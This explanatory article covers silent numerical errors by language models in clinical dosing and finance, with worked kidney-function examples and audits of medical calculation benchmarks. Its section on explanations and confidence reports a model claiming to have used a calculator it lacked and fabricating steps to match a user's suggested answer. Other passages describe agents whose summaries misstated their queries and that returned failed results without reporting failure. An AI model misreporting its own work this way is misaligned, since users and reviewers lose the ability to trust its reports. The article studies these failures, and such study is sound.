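# Silent numerical errors by language models in healthcare and finance, and what human oversight catches

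## What is a silent numerical error?

A language model is a system trained to predict text piece by piece. Hospitals, banks and accounting departments now use these models to read documents and produce numbers, such as a risk score based on a patient's notes, a suggested dose, or the revenue figure from a company's annual report. A *silent numerical error* is a wrong number that looks plausible and comes with no warning, failed calculation or visible contradiction, so someone who sees only the answer has no reason to doubt it.

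Some errors are easy to see. A spreadsheet cell that divides by zero shows an error code. A program that receives a word where it needs a number stops running. A heart rate of 7,200 beats a minute may trigger no error message, but anyone who has taken a pulse will know it is wrong, and an accountant will notice a balance sheet whose two sides differ. These errors waste time, but they seldom affect a patient or a loan, because somebody notices and fixes them first.

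Silent numerical errors are one kind of what software engineers call silent failure. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) defines silent failure as a failure whose error signal never reaches a human in a form they can act on. Wu, an independent researcher, documented 22 such incidents in a personal-assistant system built on language models, and coined the term "fail-plausible" for the worst of them, in which a model turned an internal fault into fluent, false output. In one case, a web error page got into the model's source material, and the model reported a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face that had never happened. The incidents all come from one system with one operator and were not specifically about numbers, but the idea also applies to numerical errors. A false number is probably harder to notice than a false story, because a figure like 42.5 has few details that might strike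 a reader as odd.

### Where models supply numbers

The share of physicians who use AI at work rose from 38 percent in 2023 to 81 percent in 2026, according to the American Medical Association's *AI usage among doctors doubles as confidence in technology grows*. O'Reilly (2026), in *More than 80% of physicians use AI professionally*, reports that of the nearly 1,700 doctors who answered the survey, 30 percent use AI to write discharge instructions, care plans or progress notes, 28 percent to summarise charts, and 17 percent to assist with diagnosis. The survey covered all kinds of AI and recorded tasks, not whether they involved numbers, but a discharge instruction usually contains doses, and a chart summary usually contains laboratory results.

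Risk scores are a more direct case. They use small formulas or point systems to condense a patient's data into one number, such as CURB-65 for the severity of pneumonia or CHA₂DS₂-VASc for the risk of stroke. Doctors use them to decide on triage, admission and preventive treatment. *Scalable Stewardship of an LLM-Assisted Clinical Benchmark with Physician Oversight* (Ye, Tawfik and colleagues, 2025) describes calculating these scores from written notes as a natural target for language models.

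In finance, people use models to build spreadsheets, draft credit memos (a lender's written case for or against a loan), prepare tax figures and pull numbers out of company filings. KPMG (2026) surveyed 1,013 senior finance leaders and found that active use of AI in finance departments had risen from 30 to 75 percent since 2024, and that 76 percent of organisations were using it for financial planning. Among banks, lenders and financial technology firms, 71 percent are at least piloting generative AI, which includes language models, and 54 percent are at least piloting AI of some kind in credit risk modelling, according to the Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance's *The 2026 Global AI in Financial Services Report* (2026). Of the same firms, 70 percent named invented or unreliable outputs as a leading risk. The adoption figures in both surveys may be too high, because firms with an AI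 programme are probably keener to answer a survey about AI.

### A worked example: one old blood test

The kidneys remove many drugs from the body. When they work poorly the drug builds up, and the patient needs less of it. Doctors estimate how well the kidneys work from creatinine, a waste product of muscle that healthy kidneys filter out of the blood. The Cockcroft-Gault formula, published in 1976, turns a blood creatinine level into an estimate of *creatinine clearance*, the volume of blood that the kidneys clear of creatinine each minute:

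creatinine clearance = (140 − age) × weight ÷ (72 × creatinine), times 0.85 for women

Age is in years, weight in kilograms and creatinine in milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL), according to the National Kidney Foundation. The result is in millilitres per minute (mL/min).

For an 80-year-old woman who weighs 60 kg and has a creatinine of 1.5 mg/dL, the numerator of the Cockcroft-Gault equation is (140 − 80) × 60 = 3,600 and the denominator is 72 × 1.5 = 108. Dividing gives 33.3, and multiplying by 0.85, the adjustment for women, gives an estimated creatinine clearance of 28.3 mL/min.

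If the model instead uses a creatinine of 1.0 recorded in her chart last year, when her kidneys worked better, the denominator becomes 72, the quotient 50, and the answer 42.5 mL/min. The formula and arithmetic are both correct, and 42.5 is not an unusual result for an 80-year-old woman.

She has a clot in a deep vein, and her doctor wants to give her enoxaparin, an injected anticoagulant (a drug that hinders clotting). The US label, Sanofi-Aventis' *ENOXAPARIN SODIUM injection, for subcutaneous and intravenous use* (2026), gives the treatment dose as 1 mg per kilogram every 12 hours, but only once a day for patients whose creatinine clearance is below 30 mL/min. Patients between 30 and 50 still get the twice-daily dose, but the label advises watching them closely for bleeding. At a clearance of 28.3 she should get 60 mg a day, but the outdated blood test puts it at 42.5, so she gets 120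 mg, twice as much of a drug that can cause serious bleeding. For hospital patients above the limit, the label also allows a single daily dose of 1.5 mg per kilogram, which would be 90 mg.

The same patient can go wrong in other ways. The table uses the 12-hourly dose for results of 30 or more.

| What goes wrong | Result, mL/min | Enoxaparin per day |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 28.3 | 60 mg |
| Creatinine of 1.0, from an old test | 42.5 | 120 mg |
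| Creatinine of 3.0, from a past kidney illness | 14.2 | 60 mg |
| Factor of 0.85 left out | 33.3 | 120 mg |
| Weight entered in pounds (132) | 62.3 | 120 mg |
| Creatinine entered in micromoles per litre (133) | 0.3 | 60 mg, if anyone believed the figure |

The last two rows show the same kind of error, a value in the wrong unit. The creatinine error gives an absurd result that a clinician would notice, but the weight error gives one that looks normal for a fairly healthy 80-year-old. Whether an error is silent depends on how plausible the wrong result is and who is looking at it.

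### Why size is a poor guide to harm

In the table, the old creatinine of 1.0 raises the estimate by 14.2 mL/min and doubles the dose. The old creatinine of 3.0 lowers the estimate by the same amount but doesn't change the dose, because the wrong estimate (14.2) and the correct one (28.3) are both below 30. A much smaller error could also have doubled the dose. If the model had read 1.4 instead of 1.5, the estimate would have been 30.4, only 2 mL/min too high.

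The limit of 30 is a *decision threshold*, a value at which the recommended action changes. An error of any size leaves that decision unchanged if the answer stays on the correct side of the threshold. This makes ordinary accuracy scores hard to interpret. Ye and colleagues explain that MedCalc-Bench, a public test of how well models calculate medical scores, accepts a numerical answer within 5 percent of the reference label (the answer that the benchmark treats as correct). An answer of 30.4 for a patient whose true value is 29.0 would be marked correct, even though it is on the wrong side of the limit for enoxaparin.

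Each decision also has its own threshold, so the same error can change one decision and not another. In ROCKET AF, the trial behind the use of the anticoagulant rivaroxaban to prevent strokes, patients with a clearance of 30 to 49 received a reduced dose. *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient* traces this rule into current practice. If a patient's true clearance is 42.5 and a model reports 55, the enoxaparin dose is unaffected but the rivaroxaban dose is wrong. Numbers in a chart tend to be reused, so an error that doesn't affect the first decision may still affect a later one.

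Finance also has many thresholds. Many loan contracts cap a company's debt at some multiple of its yearly earnings. Suppose the cap is 4, the company owes $48 million, and it earned $11 million this year and $13 million last year. The correct ratio is 4.4, which breaches the contract. A model that uses last year's earnings returns 3.7, and the lender does nothing. Other financial uses have no cut-off, so the harm depends on the size of the error. An investor who pays a share price taken from a faulty valuation loses more the further off the valuation is.

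### Kinds of error

An *extraction error* occurs when the model takes the wrong value from a document, such as last year's creatinine or earnings. A *formula error* occurs when it applies the wrong equation, scoring rule or version of a rule, such as leaving out the 0.85. An *arithmetic error* occurs when the inputs and formula are right but the result is wrong, as when a model works out 3,600 ÷ 108 as 36 and gets a final answer of 30.6. A language model working without a calculator can make this mistake because it produces digits the same way it produces words.

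Ye and colleagues found real examples in the answer key of MedCalc-Bench, whose makers had used the language model GPT-4 to extract values from patient notes. In one case, GPT-4 seems to have mistaken hemoglobin for albumin, another blood protein, and recorded a physically impossible albumin level. In another, the scoring program counted one item twice on the Glasgow Coma Scale, a measure of consciousness. That fault was in ordinary code, so language models are not the only source of formula errors. The albumin case shows that silent and visible errors are not always easy to separate, because an impossible value reveals an error only if somebody looks at it, and this one remained in a published benchmark.

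A third case from the same answer key fits none of these types. The question asked for a sodium level corrected for high blood sugar, but the patient's blood sugar was low, so no number is correct. The right response is *abstention*, in which the model declines to give a number because the information is missing or unsuitable.

Errors also differ in what is wrong with the number. In a *unit* error, the model confuses pounds with kilograms, or thousands of dollars with millions. In a *period* error, it takes a value from the wrong date or financial year. Most of the extraction errors above are of this kind. In a *definition* error, it confuses two quantities with similar names, such as net profit and operating profit.

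A notorious example of the last involves kidney function. Laboratories now routinely report an estimated glomerular filtration rate, or eGFR, which measures how fast the kidneys filter blood. The US drug regulator's guidance, *Pharmacokinetics in Patients with Impaired Renal Function* (FDA, 2024), lists eGFR separately from creatinine clearance and notes that laboratories usually scale it to a standard body surface area of 1.73 square metres. Using it for dosing requires multiplying it by the patient's own body surface area and dividing by 1.73. *Direct Oral Anticoagulants in the Cardiorenal Patient* reports that this step is often omitted and describes eGFR and creatinine clearance as different quantities, "not merely different formulae".

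The 2021 CKD-EPI equation, a standard way of calculating eGFR, gives about 35 for the 80-year-old woman. If a model reports that figure as her creatinine clearance, it has used the right blood test and calculated correctly, but the result again puts her above 30. *Accuracy of freely available online GFR calculators using the CKD-EPI equation* warns about this substitution in elderly patients, because the higher eGFR can lead to excessive doses and, with anticoagulants, to bleeding.

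Experts no longer much like the Cockcroft-Gault formula. The National Kidney Foundation's *Cockcroft-Gault Equation for Estimating Creatinine Clearance* points out that it came from data on 249 white men, that the 0.85 factor for women was estimated rather than measured, and that blood tests for creatinine have changed since. The foundation wants doctors to move to eGFR, adjusted for body size. But drug labels still use the old formula, as *Renal Dose Adjustment in European Primary Care* observes. So 28.3 is the right number for applying the enoxaparin label, though doctors could reasonably argue about whether it is the best estimate of her kidney function. The 42.5 is still wrong, because it is based on a blood test from last year.

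*Biased numbers* tend to be too high or too low for a whole group of cases, or they change with a fact that should not affect them. For example, a model might suggest a slightly higher interest rate whenever the applicant's name sounds foreign. Each rate may fall within the range that a loan officer would accept, so the bias shows only when someone compares many answers or asks the same question twice with the name changed.

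### Human oversight and automation bias

*Human oversight* is a person's review of a model's output, with the power to correct or reject it. The reviewer may look only at the output and the inputs the model supplied, or may also check those inputs against the source records. A pharmacist reviewing the enoxaparin order might find a clearance of 42.5 reasonable for a woman of 80, or recalculate it with the model's creatinine of 1.0 and get 42.5 again. The pharmacist might instead check the dates in the laboratory results and find this morning's creatinine of 1.5. Only this last check exposes the error, because a silent error by definition passes a plausibility check.

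Checking an answer against its source takes scarce expert time. When Ye and colleagues had three physicians settle disputed scores, the physicians worked from the patient's notes, in most cases without seeing either earlier answer, and covered 50 of more than a thousand cases. Human readers do catch errors that machines miss. In Wu's system, a person looking at the output discovered roughly 70 percent of the silent failures found so far, some of which had lasted for weeks.

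*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept a machine's output and discount evidence against it. The pharmacist would show it if she saw the 1.5, noticed that it did not match, and let the order stand because she assumed the system was right. If she never opened the laboratory results, she would also miss the error, but she would have no contrary evidence to discount. Most experiments on reviewers have tested errors of fact or diagnosis, where a knowledgeable person can sometimes tell that an answer is wrong without looking anything up. Expertise helps much less with a year-old creatinine of 1.0, because the value itself is plausible.

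## How does a language model arrive at a wrong number?

The model's only mistake in the kidney example was using an old creatinine value from the chart. Other steps can fail too. To answer a question with a number, a model has to read the request, find the values, choose a formula, convert units, compute, and report the result.

Suppose a lender asks for a European supplier's operating profit per employee last year, in dollars. The supplier made €6.24 million with an average of 120 employees, and a euro is worth $1.10. The right answer is 6,240,000 ÷ 120 × 1.10 = $57,200. The table shows the result when one step fails and the others are done correctly.

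| Step | What goes wrong | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Read the request | Uses net profit (€4.32 million) | $39,600 |
| Find the values | Uses the previous year's operating profit (€5.76 million) | $52,800 |
| Choose the formula | Divides by the 125 employees at year end | $54,912 |
| Convert units | Divides by 1.10 instead of multiplying | $47,273 |
| Compute | Adds 52,000 and 5,200 incorrectly | $58,200 |
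| Report | Swaps two digits while copying the result | $52,700 |

A lender who had never seen the supplier's accounts could believe any of these.

### Small failure rates multiply

If each step succeeds 98 percent of the time, and failures are independent, five steps all succeed with probability 0.98⁵, or about 90 percent. A sixth step lowers that to 89 percent. A credit memo with 20 six-step figures would have about a 9 percent chance of getting them all right. To get a single six-step figure right 99 percent of the time, each step has to succeed about 99.8 percent of the time. Real failures aren't fully independent, since a badly scanned filing can cause errors at several steps, so these percentages are only a rough guide.

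Medical scores show the same pattern. *MedCalc-Bench Doesn't Measure What You Think* (Krohn-Grimberghe, 2026) divides the task into extracting the values, recalling the formula and doing the arithmetic, and notes that a failure at any step makes the answer wrong. Some models took values from the wrong hospital admission when a note described several. Others used a different version of a formula from the one the benchmark expected, or made small errors with logarithms and exponents.

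When Krohn-Grimberghe added the formula to the prompt, the accuracy of GLM-4.6V, a mid-range model, rose from 52 to 82 percent. Krohn-Grimberghe attributes about 30 percentage points of the benchmark's difficulty to recalling formulas, 5 to 13 to arithmetic and 3 to 5 to extraction. The last two estimates are less certain. The arithmetic estimate comes from comparing mid-range models with GPT-5.2-Thinking, a stronger model that had tools and probably also read the notes better. Extraction is likely to cause a larger share of errors in a hospital, where a chart can run to hundreds of pages, than in the benchmark, which supplies only a short case description.

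### Numbers as tokens

A program called a tokenizer cuts text into *tokens*, which are words, pieces of words or short runs of digits, so a language model receives a number as one or more tokens rather than as a quantity. According to *Value-Aware Numerical Representations for Transformer Language Models* (2026), Qwen models and early Llama models give every digit its own token, while newer Llama models and OpenAI's recent open models have a token for every number of one, two or three digits.

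GPT-5 also groups digits in threes from the left (Bie, Dick and colleagues, 2026, *AI-rithmetic*). It receives 624000 as 624-000 and 6240000 as 624-000-0. The token 624 stands for 624 thousand in the first number and 6.24 million in the second, and the model has to infer its value from the tokens that follow. Accountants avoid this problem by using commas, which group digits from the right. Earlier work that Bie and colleagues cite found that such separators made GPT-4 more accurate at arithmetic.

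Models do extract information about a number's size from these fragments, but they can't always use it to answer a question. In *LLMs Know More About Numbers than They Can Say*, Yuchi, Du and Eisner (2026) asked seven small open models which of two numbers was larger when one was in scientific notation, such as 5.7 × 10² and 580. They also trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activity, to pick the larger number. The probe was right more than 90 percent of the time, but the models answered correctly only 50 to 70 percent of the time, when guessing would score 50. GPT-4.1, a larger model, answered correctly 94 percent of the time. Mixed notation is common in medicine, where laboratories report platelet counts in forms such as 150 × 10⁹ per litre.

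### Arithmetic without a calculator

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic, 2025) is the best-known study of how a model adds. It traced the internal activity of Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from 2024, as the model added 36 and 59. Two pathways worked in parallel. One estimated the sum at about 92, by adding something near 36 to something near 60. The other determined the last digit, using a memorised rule that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5. Together they gave 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

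This suggests how a plausible error could arise. If the rough estimate were as low as 88, the nearest number ending in 5 would be 85, which is off by ten but has the correct last digit. Lindsey and colleagues didn't test this, and they caution that their method gave satisfying insight into only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Later work found that a model's accuracy can also vary a lot with how a calculation is written. Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, gave three Llama models the same calculations as symbols, as word problems and as lines of Python code, which the models read but did not run. The models relied heavily on the same small set of neurons for all three forms, each neuron responding to a simple pattern such as a result within a certain range. But on multiplications with answers below 1,000, Llama-3-8B was right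 97 percent of the time with code, 75 percent with symbols and 65 percent with word problems.

Naganna and colleagues then copied the activity of the shared neurons from a successful attempt into a failed attempt at the same calculation. This corrected more than 97 percent of the failures in addition and subtraction, and 80 to 85 percent in multiplication. So the model could often do the calculation but failed because of the wording. A model that passes a test written in symbols may do worse when the same calculation appears in a paragraph of a patient's notes.

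The second direction concerns longer numbers, where carrying matters. A model writes its answer from left to right, so it has to predict the carry from columns it hasn't reached, whereas people add from right to left and know each carry before they need it. In *The Shape of Addition*, Wen, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied how a small model, Qwen3-4B, adds three ten-digit numbers. They concluded that the model keeps a continuous estimate of the carry and then rounds it down.

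In 123 + 392 + 136, the tens column adds up to 14 and the ones column to 11. Measured in hundreds, that is 1.4 + 0.11 = 1.51, so the carry into the hundreds column is 1. The model's estimate of this value contains random noise, with a standard deviation that Wen and colleagues put at about 0.05. At 1.51, the noise almost never changes the carry. At 1.98, it pushes the estimate past 2 about a third of the time, which makes the hundreds digit one too high. The errors they measured followed this pattern, peaking when the true value was close to a whole number.

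This resembles the account of 36 + 59, since both combine an exact calculation on single digits with an approximate sense of the rest. There is still no unified understanding of how models do arithmetic, according to *Disentangling Mathematical Reasoning in LLMs* (2026). But the approximation doesn't seem to be built into the technology. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan (2026) trained a small model on multiplication in a suitable format, and it developed an explicit representation of the carry. Satariyan's explanation is that large models never learned one because their training data didn't force them to.

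Larger commercial models make the same kinds of mistake. Bie and colleagues, who work at Google, asked models to add two numbers of 1 to 100 digits and write only the answer. At 20 digits most models already made some errors. Two kinds of mistake accounted for 92 percent of the errors by Gemini 2.5 Pro, 88 percent of those by Claude Opus 4.1 and 63 percent of those by GPT-5:

- A *misalignment* shifts one number sideways before adding, as if 4,100 were 41,000. GPT-5 made mostly this mistake, and it did better when the number of digits was a multiple of three, which suggests that leftover tokens of one or two digits cause some of the trouble.
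- A *close carry* error occurs when a column adds up to 9 and the model carries anyway, or adds up to 10 and it doesn't. For example, $4,152 + $3,246 is $7,398. A model that carries from the tens column, where 5 + 4 makes only 9, gives $7,498.

The second kind of error is harder to notice because it usually changes very little of the answer. In several models, these errors appeared to be independent of each other, so if a model gets each close carry wrong with probability *p*, it gets a sum with *n* of them right with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. About one column in five is a close carry. With a failure rate of 1 percent, a model would get a 75-digit sum with 15 close carries right 86 percent of the time, and a ten-digit sum with two of them right 98 percent of the time.

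Hospitals and banks seldom add 75-digit numbers, and even small models do well on simple sums. The four models in *Modular Arithmetic* (2025), three of them small, got between 98.5 and 100 percent of such sums right. In practice, the greater risk probably comes from calculations with several operations, such as compound interest or a formula with exponents.

### The ORCA benchmark

In *The ORCA Benchmark*, Herambourg, Siuda and colleagues tested five models in October 2025 on 500 everyday calculations of that kind, covering finance, health, physics and other subjects. Gemini 2.5 Flash got 63.0 percent right, Grok 4 62.8, DeepSeek V3.2 52.0, ChatGPT-5 49.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 45.2. Scores ranged from 42 to 77 percent in finance and economics, and from 45 to 55 percent in health and sport.

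Rounding and precision problems accounted for 35 percent of the errors, calculation mistakes for 33 percent, wrong formulas for 13 percent, wrong assumptions for 12 percent and wrong input values for 5 percent. The questions supplied most of the inputs, so the benchmark provides little evidence about extraction errors.

These scores probably make the models look worse than they were. Most of the authors work for Omni Calculator, whose online calculators supplied the reference answers. An answer had to match every digit the calculator displayed. For a body mass index of 31.874, the reference was 31.9, so 31.8 counted as wrong. If the rounding errors counted as correct, average accuracy would rise from about 54 to about 70 percent. Herambourg and colleagues used the ordinary chat interfaces and don't state whether any model ran code or used a calculator, so the results can't be read as a test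 of unaided arithmetic.

At least one reference label is also debatable. The question was how much a 35-year-old with $40,000 would have at 67 after saving $500 a month at 7 percent, compounded annually. The benchmark's answer was $1,009,919.76. Grok 4 gave $1,056,211.38, and Herambourg and colleagues attributed the difference to an error in compounding the $40,000. But Grok's figure is exactly right if each year's $6,000 is deposited at the start of the year instead of the end, and the question didn't specify which. The difference more likely came from a different reading of the question than from an arithmetic error.

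Other errors were real and large. ChatGPT-5 gave the odds of matching five of six lottery numbers as 1 in 401,397 instead of 1 in 520,521, an error few readers would notice.

Newer models do better when they are given formulas and tools. With both, Krohn-Grimberghe estimates that GPT-5.2-Thinking would score 95 to 97 percent on MedCalc-Bench. He had to estimate because the model attempted only the questions that GLM-4.6V had got wrong. The two benchmarks also differ too much for a direct comparison.

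### What running code fixes

Language models make fewer arithmetic errors when they write a short program and have a computer run it, which is a form of tool use. In the addition tests by Bie and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Pro with code execution stayed close to perfect, while the other models got worse as the numbers grew longer. Its few errors came when it didn't use the tool, or used it and miscopied the result.

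A program can still return a wrong number if the model gives it the wrong data or definition. If the model enters last year's profit instead of this year's, the program returns a precise answer for the wrong year. *Trace Integrity for LLM Data Agents* (Dutta and Moharir, 2026) gives the example of a business analyst who wants to find last quarter's best region by average revenue per active customer, with trial accounts left out. A database query could use total revenue instead of the average, include trial accounts, or use the calendar quarter instead of the financial one, and still return the name of a region. In a hospital, a query might select patients by visit date when the question was about diagnosis date.

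Dutta and Moharir tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on 100 questions about databases. When it wrote queries directly, 84 of them ran, but only 20 gave the right answer. The other 64 returned a wrong result with no error message. Some of those results may have come from defensible readings of a vague question, since the test accepted only one answer. But 11 of the 20 correct answers came from queries that failed the study's checks, for example because they joined or filtered the data wrongly. Such a query can start giving wrong answers the next time the database is updated.

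A larger study found the same problem in systems that plan, write and check their own code. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) ran one such system, DS-STAR, on 1,054 data-analysis tasks, 450 of them about financial data. It scored zero on 580 tasks, and in 405 of those (70 percent) it delivered a normal-looking result and reported no failure. One system was asked to put two top-five rankings side by side, but it paired every entry in the first with every entry in the second and returned a tidy table of 25 rows. In another case, a system combined two tables and lost a year of data without reporting it.

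The most common silent error was choosing the wrong data or the wrong scope, which affected 17.6 percent of the results that DS-STAR delivered. Yan and colleagues built a system that checks each operation against the source data, but it reduced this figure only to 15.6 percent. It reduced faulty transformations, such as badly joined tables, much more, from 12.4 to 3.7 percent. A program can detect that a join has no matching condition more easily than it can tell which year the user meant.

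### Explanations and confidence

Worked steps and a confident tone are not good evidence that a number is right, but many people judge an answer they can't check by how it is presented.

Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku how it had added 36 and 59. It described the schoolbook method of adding the ones, carrying the 1, and adding the tens, but their tracing showed that it had used the two pathways instead. They attribute the mismatch to training, in which a model learns to explain arithmetic by imitating people's written explanations but learns to do arithmetic through a separate process that nobody designed step by step.

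In this case the answer was right, so the false explanation did no harm. The researchers also gave the model a problem it couldn't solve, which required the cosine of 23,423. The model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the tracing showed no sign of a calculation. In another version, the user said they had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The last step was to multiply the cosine by 5, so the model worked backwards from 4 and presented 0.8 as the cosine. When the researchers changed the user's answer, the model's steps changed to match it. An analyst who writes "I get 3.7, can you confirm?" may therefore get a neat derivation of 3.7 whether or not 3.7 is correct.

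A model's description of its code can also be wrong. In one version of their test, Dutta and Moharir had the model summarise its plan in plain language before it wrote the query. Of 100 queries, 83 ran, but only 67 led to an answer consistent with both the query and the summary. A user who read only the summary could believe that the query excluded trial accounts when it didn't.

Worked steps are still useful because they show the inputs and the formula, so a person can check both. But a calculation that uses a year-old creatinine result looks the same as one that uses this morning's.

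A model can also give a confidence level with its answer. These levels are informative if the model is *calibrated*, meaning that about 90 percent of the answers it gives with 90 percent confidence are right. But a model may not have a clear internal signal of whether it is right. Wen and colleagues trained a probe to tell from Qwen3-4B's internal activity whether the digit it was producing was correct. On a sample split evenly between right and wrong digits, the probe was right 82 percent of the time. This is well above chance, but the same kind of probe could identify the digit the model was about to write 99 percent of the time. The researchers also found that ambiguity increased gradually near errors, with no sharp boundary between right and wrong. These results are for pure arithmetic. In other tasks, a model may also misread the question and report high confidence that is justified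 only for the different question it answered.

Asking again may not help either. *Confident and Wrong* (2026) studied AI agents that fix software faults, so the errors were faulty programs rather than wrong numbers. It examined cases in which an agent submitted a fix on all five attempts and all five failed. The five fixes resembled one another much more than fixes for different problems did. That comparison is weak, since even independent attempts at the same problem would have a lot in common, but it fits the study's conclusion that the agents tended to repeat the same mistake. Shorter attempts were also somewhat more likely to fail in this way.

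## How often are clinical calculations and doses wrong?

Most of the evidence on clinical calculation comes from MedCalc-Bench, a test that researchers at the US National Institutes of Health and five American medical schools released in 2024. Each question provides a patient note and requires the model to calculate one result, such as the patient's creatinine clearance. The notes are anonymized real cases from published medical articles. The questions cover 55 calculators listed as the most used on MDCalc, a website popular with US doctors.

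*Medmarks* (2026) describes the calculators as either equation-based or rule-based. Equation-based calculators apply a formula and return a number, a date or a length of time. Rule-based ones, such as the HEART score for chest pain, add up points for the criteria a patient meets. The 5 percent tolerance applies only to equations, and a points score must match the reference label exactly. The benchmark grades only the final answer, so it doesn't distinguish between extraction, formula and arithmetic errors.

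When MedCalc-Bench appeared, GPT-4 got 50.9 percent of the answers right after seeing one worked example. Many later results were no better. Ye and colleagues list 34.0 percent for o3-mini and 48.1 percent for DeepSeek-R1, both without an example, though a system of several GPT-4o agents with tools reached 67.7 percent. Mistakes in the benchmark's answer key account for a good part of the apparent error rate, which ranges from about a third to two thirds across these results.

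### The Stanford audit

To build the answer key, GPT-3.5 matched notes to calculators, GPT-4 extracted the values, and the researchers' Python scripts computed the labels. The researchers then reviewed all 1,047 test cases by hand before publishing the labels.

Ye and colleagues at Stanford University audited the key in three phases. They automated the first two so that physicians would spend time only on the most disputed cases.

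In phase one, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro checked each label five times against the note, the values GPT-4 had extracted and the scoring rule, which it could look up on the web. A label counted as a likely error only if at least four of the five checks flagged it. 279 labels (26.6 percent) met this threshold, across 40 of the 55 calculators. A physician reviewed seven of these assessments and agreed with all of them.

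In phase two, Gemini calculated the answers from scratch, this time seeing only the note and the question. It could search the web, run code or abstain. Gemini ran five times on each case, and an answer became the new label if at least four runs agreed on it, or if three agreed and another was close. This produced new labels for 887 cases. In 220 of them the new label differed from the old one by more than 5 percent, and in another 66 the runs agreed that the question had no computable answer. Those 286 cases are 27.3 percent of the test, hence the audit's main finding that at least 27 percent of the labels are probably wrong or impossible to compute.

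In phase three, three physicians worked out 50 of the disputed cases themselves. They agreed with the original label in 10 cases (20 percent) and with the new one in 37 (74 percent). On average, the original labels differed from the physicians' answers by 73 percent and the new ones by 20 percent, with each difference measured as a percentage of the average of the label and the physicians' answer.

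When GPT-4 confused hemoglobin with albumin, the resulting label was far off. The question asked for the patient's anion gap, a measure used to investigate excess acid in the blood, corrected for albumin. His sodium was 136, his chloride 101 and his bicarbonate 5, so the uncorrected gap was 136 − 101 − 5 = 30. That is far above normal and fits the note's description of dangerously acidic blood. The note gave no albumin level. Using his hemoglobin of 17.1 instead made the standard correction 2.5 × (4 − 17.1) = −32.75 and the label 30 − 32.75 = −2.75. A model lost the mark if it sensibly abstained, but would have earned it by repeating GPT-4's mistake.

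### How firm is the 27 percent?

"At least" is a little too strong, because the figure assumes that the new label is right whenever the two differ. The physicians agreed with the original label in a fifth of the disputes they saw. If that share held for all 286 cases, about 229 of the original labels would be wrong, or 22 percent of the test. But the count leaves out the 160 cases in which the Gemini runs did not match, and those are probably harder than average. The true figure is likely between a fifth and a third.

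The 20 percent agreement also applies only to disputed cases. Ye and colleagues ranked these by the size of the disagreement and drew their sample from that list, so the figure doesn't mean that 80 percent of all labels were wrong.

The physicians are a limited standard as well. Only one of them reviewed each case, all three were authors of the audit, and physicians make calculation errors too. Without a second review of each case, the audit couldn't measure how often two doctors reach the same number, or show how many of the 13 disagreements with the new labels were Gemini's mistakes and how many were the physician's.

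Voting among the five runs can miss errors they share, because all five used the same model and instructions. If Gemini consistently misread a scoring rule, all five would agree on the wrong answer, and more runs would not fix this. For the same reason, the close match between phase one (26.6 percent) and phase two (27.3 percent) is weaker confirmation than it looks. Ye and colleagues corrected for some of this. When a physician's answer revealed that Gemini had a systematic problem with a rule, they revised the other labels that depended on it.

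Some labels can't be corrected because the question has more than one defensible answer. A note may cover months of a patient's care, while the question doesn't specify whether to calculate the score at admission, at the worst point or at discharge. The rules for a calculation can also change. Doctors convert opioid doses to an equivalent amount of morphine to judge the risk of overdose. For methadone doses above 60 mg a day, the multiplier was 12 under older US guidance and is 4.7 under current guidance. A dose of 70 mg a day is therefore equivalent to 840 mg of morphine under the older rule, which some US states still appear to use, or 329 mg under the current one.

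### What the wrong labels did

Errors in the original labels made models look less accurate than they were. In February 2026, Ye and colleagues tested four frontier models, with web search and code execution, on the 887 cases that had new labels. The models scored from 62.5 to 69.4 percent against the original labels and 16 to 23 points higher against the corrected ones. Correcting the labels lowered the apparent error rate from more than 30 percent to less than 22 percent.

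The corrected scores may be slightly too high. Gemini produced most of the new labels, so a model that makes the same mistakes as Gemini would get credit for them. The 887 cases also exclude those on which Gemini's answers were inconsistent.

Developers also use such labels for training, so Ye and colleagues trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, a small open model, one on the original labels and one on the recomputed ones. Before training, both copies got 28 percent of the 50 physician-reviewed cases right. Afterwards, the copy trained on the original labels got 38.4 percent right and the other got 51.9 percent. On a medical exam and two later versions of MedCalc-Bench, the two copies differed by only about one percentage point. The model trained on the bad labels mainly learned the peculiarities of one answer key, and a company that tested it only against that key would have mistaken this for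 progress.

### Faults in the calculators

The Stanford audit mostly compared answers. Krohn-Grimberghe checked the code of all 55 calculators against their clinical sources and found more than 20 errors. These were formula errors in ordinary software, and several would have been very hard to notice from the results.

One fault was a spelling mistake in the code for the Charlson Comorbidity Index, which adds up points for a patient's long-term illnesses. The code looked for liver disease under the name "liver_diease", which never contained any data, so every patient with liver disease got zero points for it. The program returned the lower score without crashing or printing a warning, and a model that counted the liver disease correctly was marked wrong. A similar fault affected APACHE II, which rates the severity of illness in intensive care. Two parts of the code used different names for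 the same item, so patients never received their points for chronic disease.

Another fault was in the code for estimating kidney function, which divided a man's creatinine by 0.7. The 2021 CKD-EPI equation uses 0.9 for men and 0.7 for women. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine of 1.4 mg/dL, the correct equation gives an eGFR of about 58 and the faulty one about 43. Either would be an ordinary result for a man with some kidney disease.

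The largest error on the list was in converting fentanyl skin patches to morphine, where the code multiplied by 0.13 instead of 2.4. A patch that releases 25 micrograms an hour is equivalent to 60 mg of morphine a day, but the code gave about 3 mg.

One of the listed changes was more an update than a bug fix, replacing MELD-Na, a score for liver disease, with the newer MELD 3.0. Krohn-Grimberghe worked alone and used language models to help review the code, so the audit could contain shared errors. But anyone can check a misspelt name or a wrong coefficient against the source.

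Corrected versions of MedCalc-Bench have been released since November 2025, and the current one is called MedCalc-Bench Verified. Some faults remained after the first rounds of correction. Krohn-Grimberghe examined 58 GPT-5.2-Thinking answers that were marked wrong on the verified test and attributed 19 of the 58 to the labels or the grading, including ten to the APACHE II mismatch. He relied partly on the model's assessment of its answers, so the exact split is uncertain.

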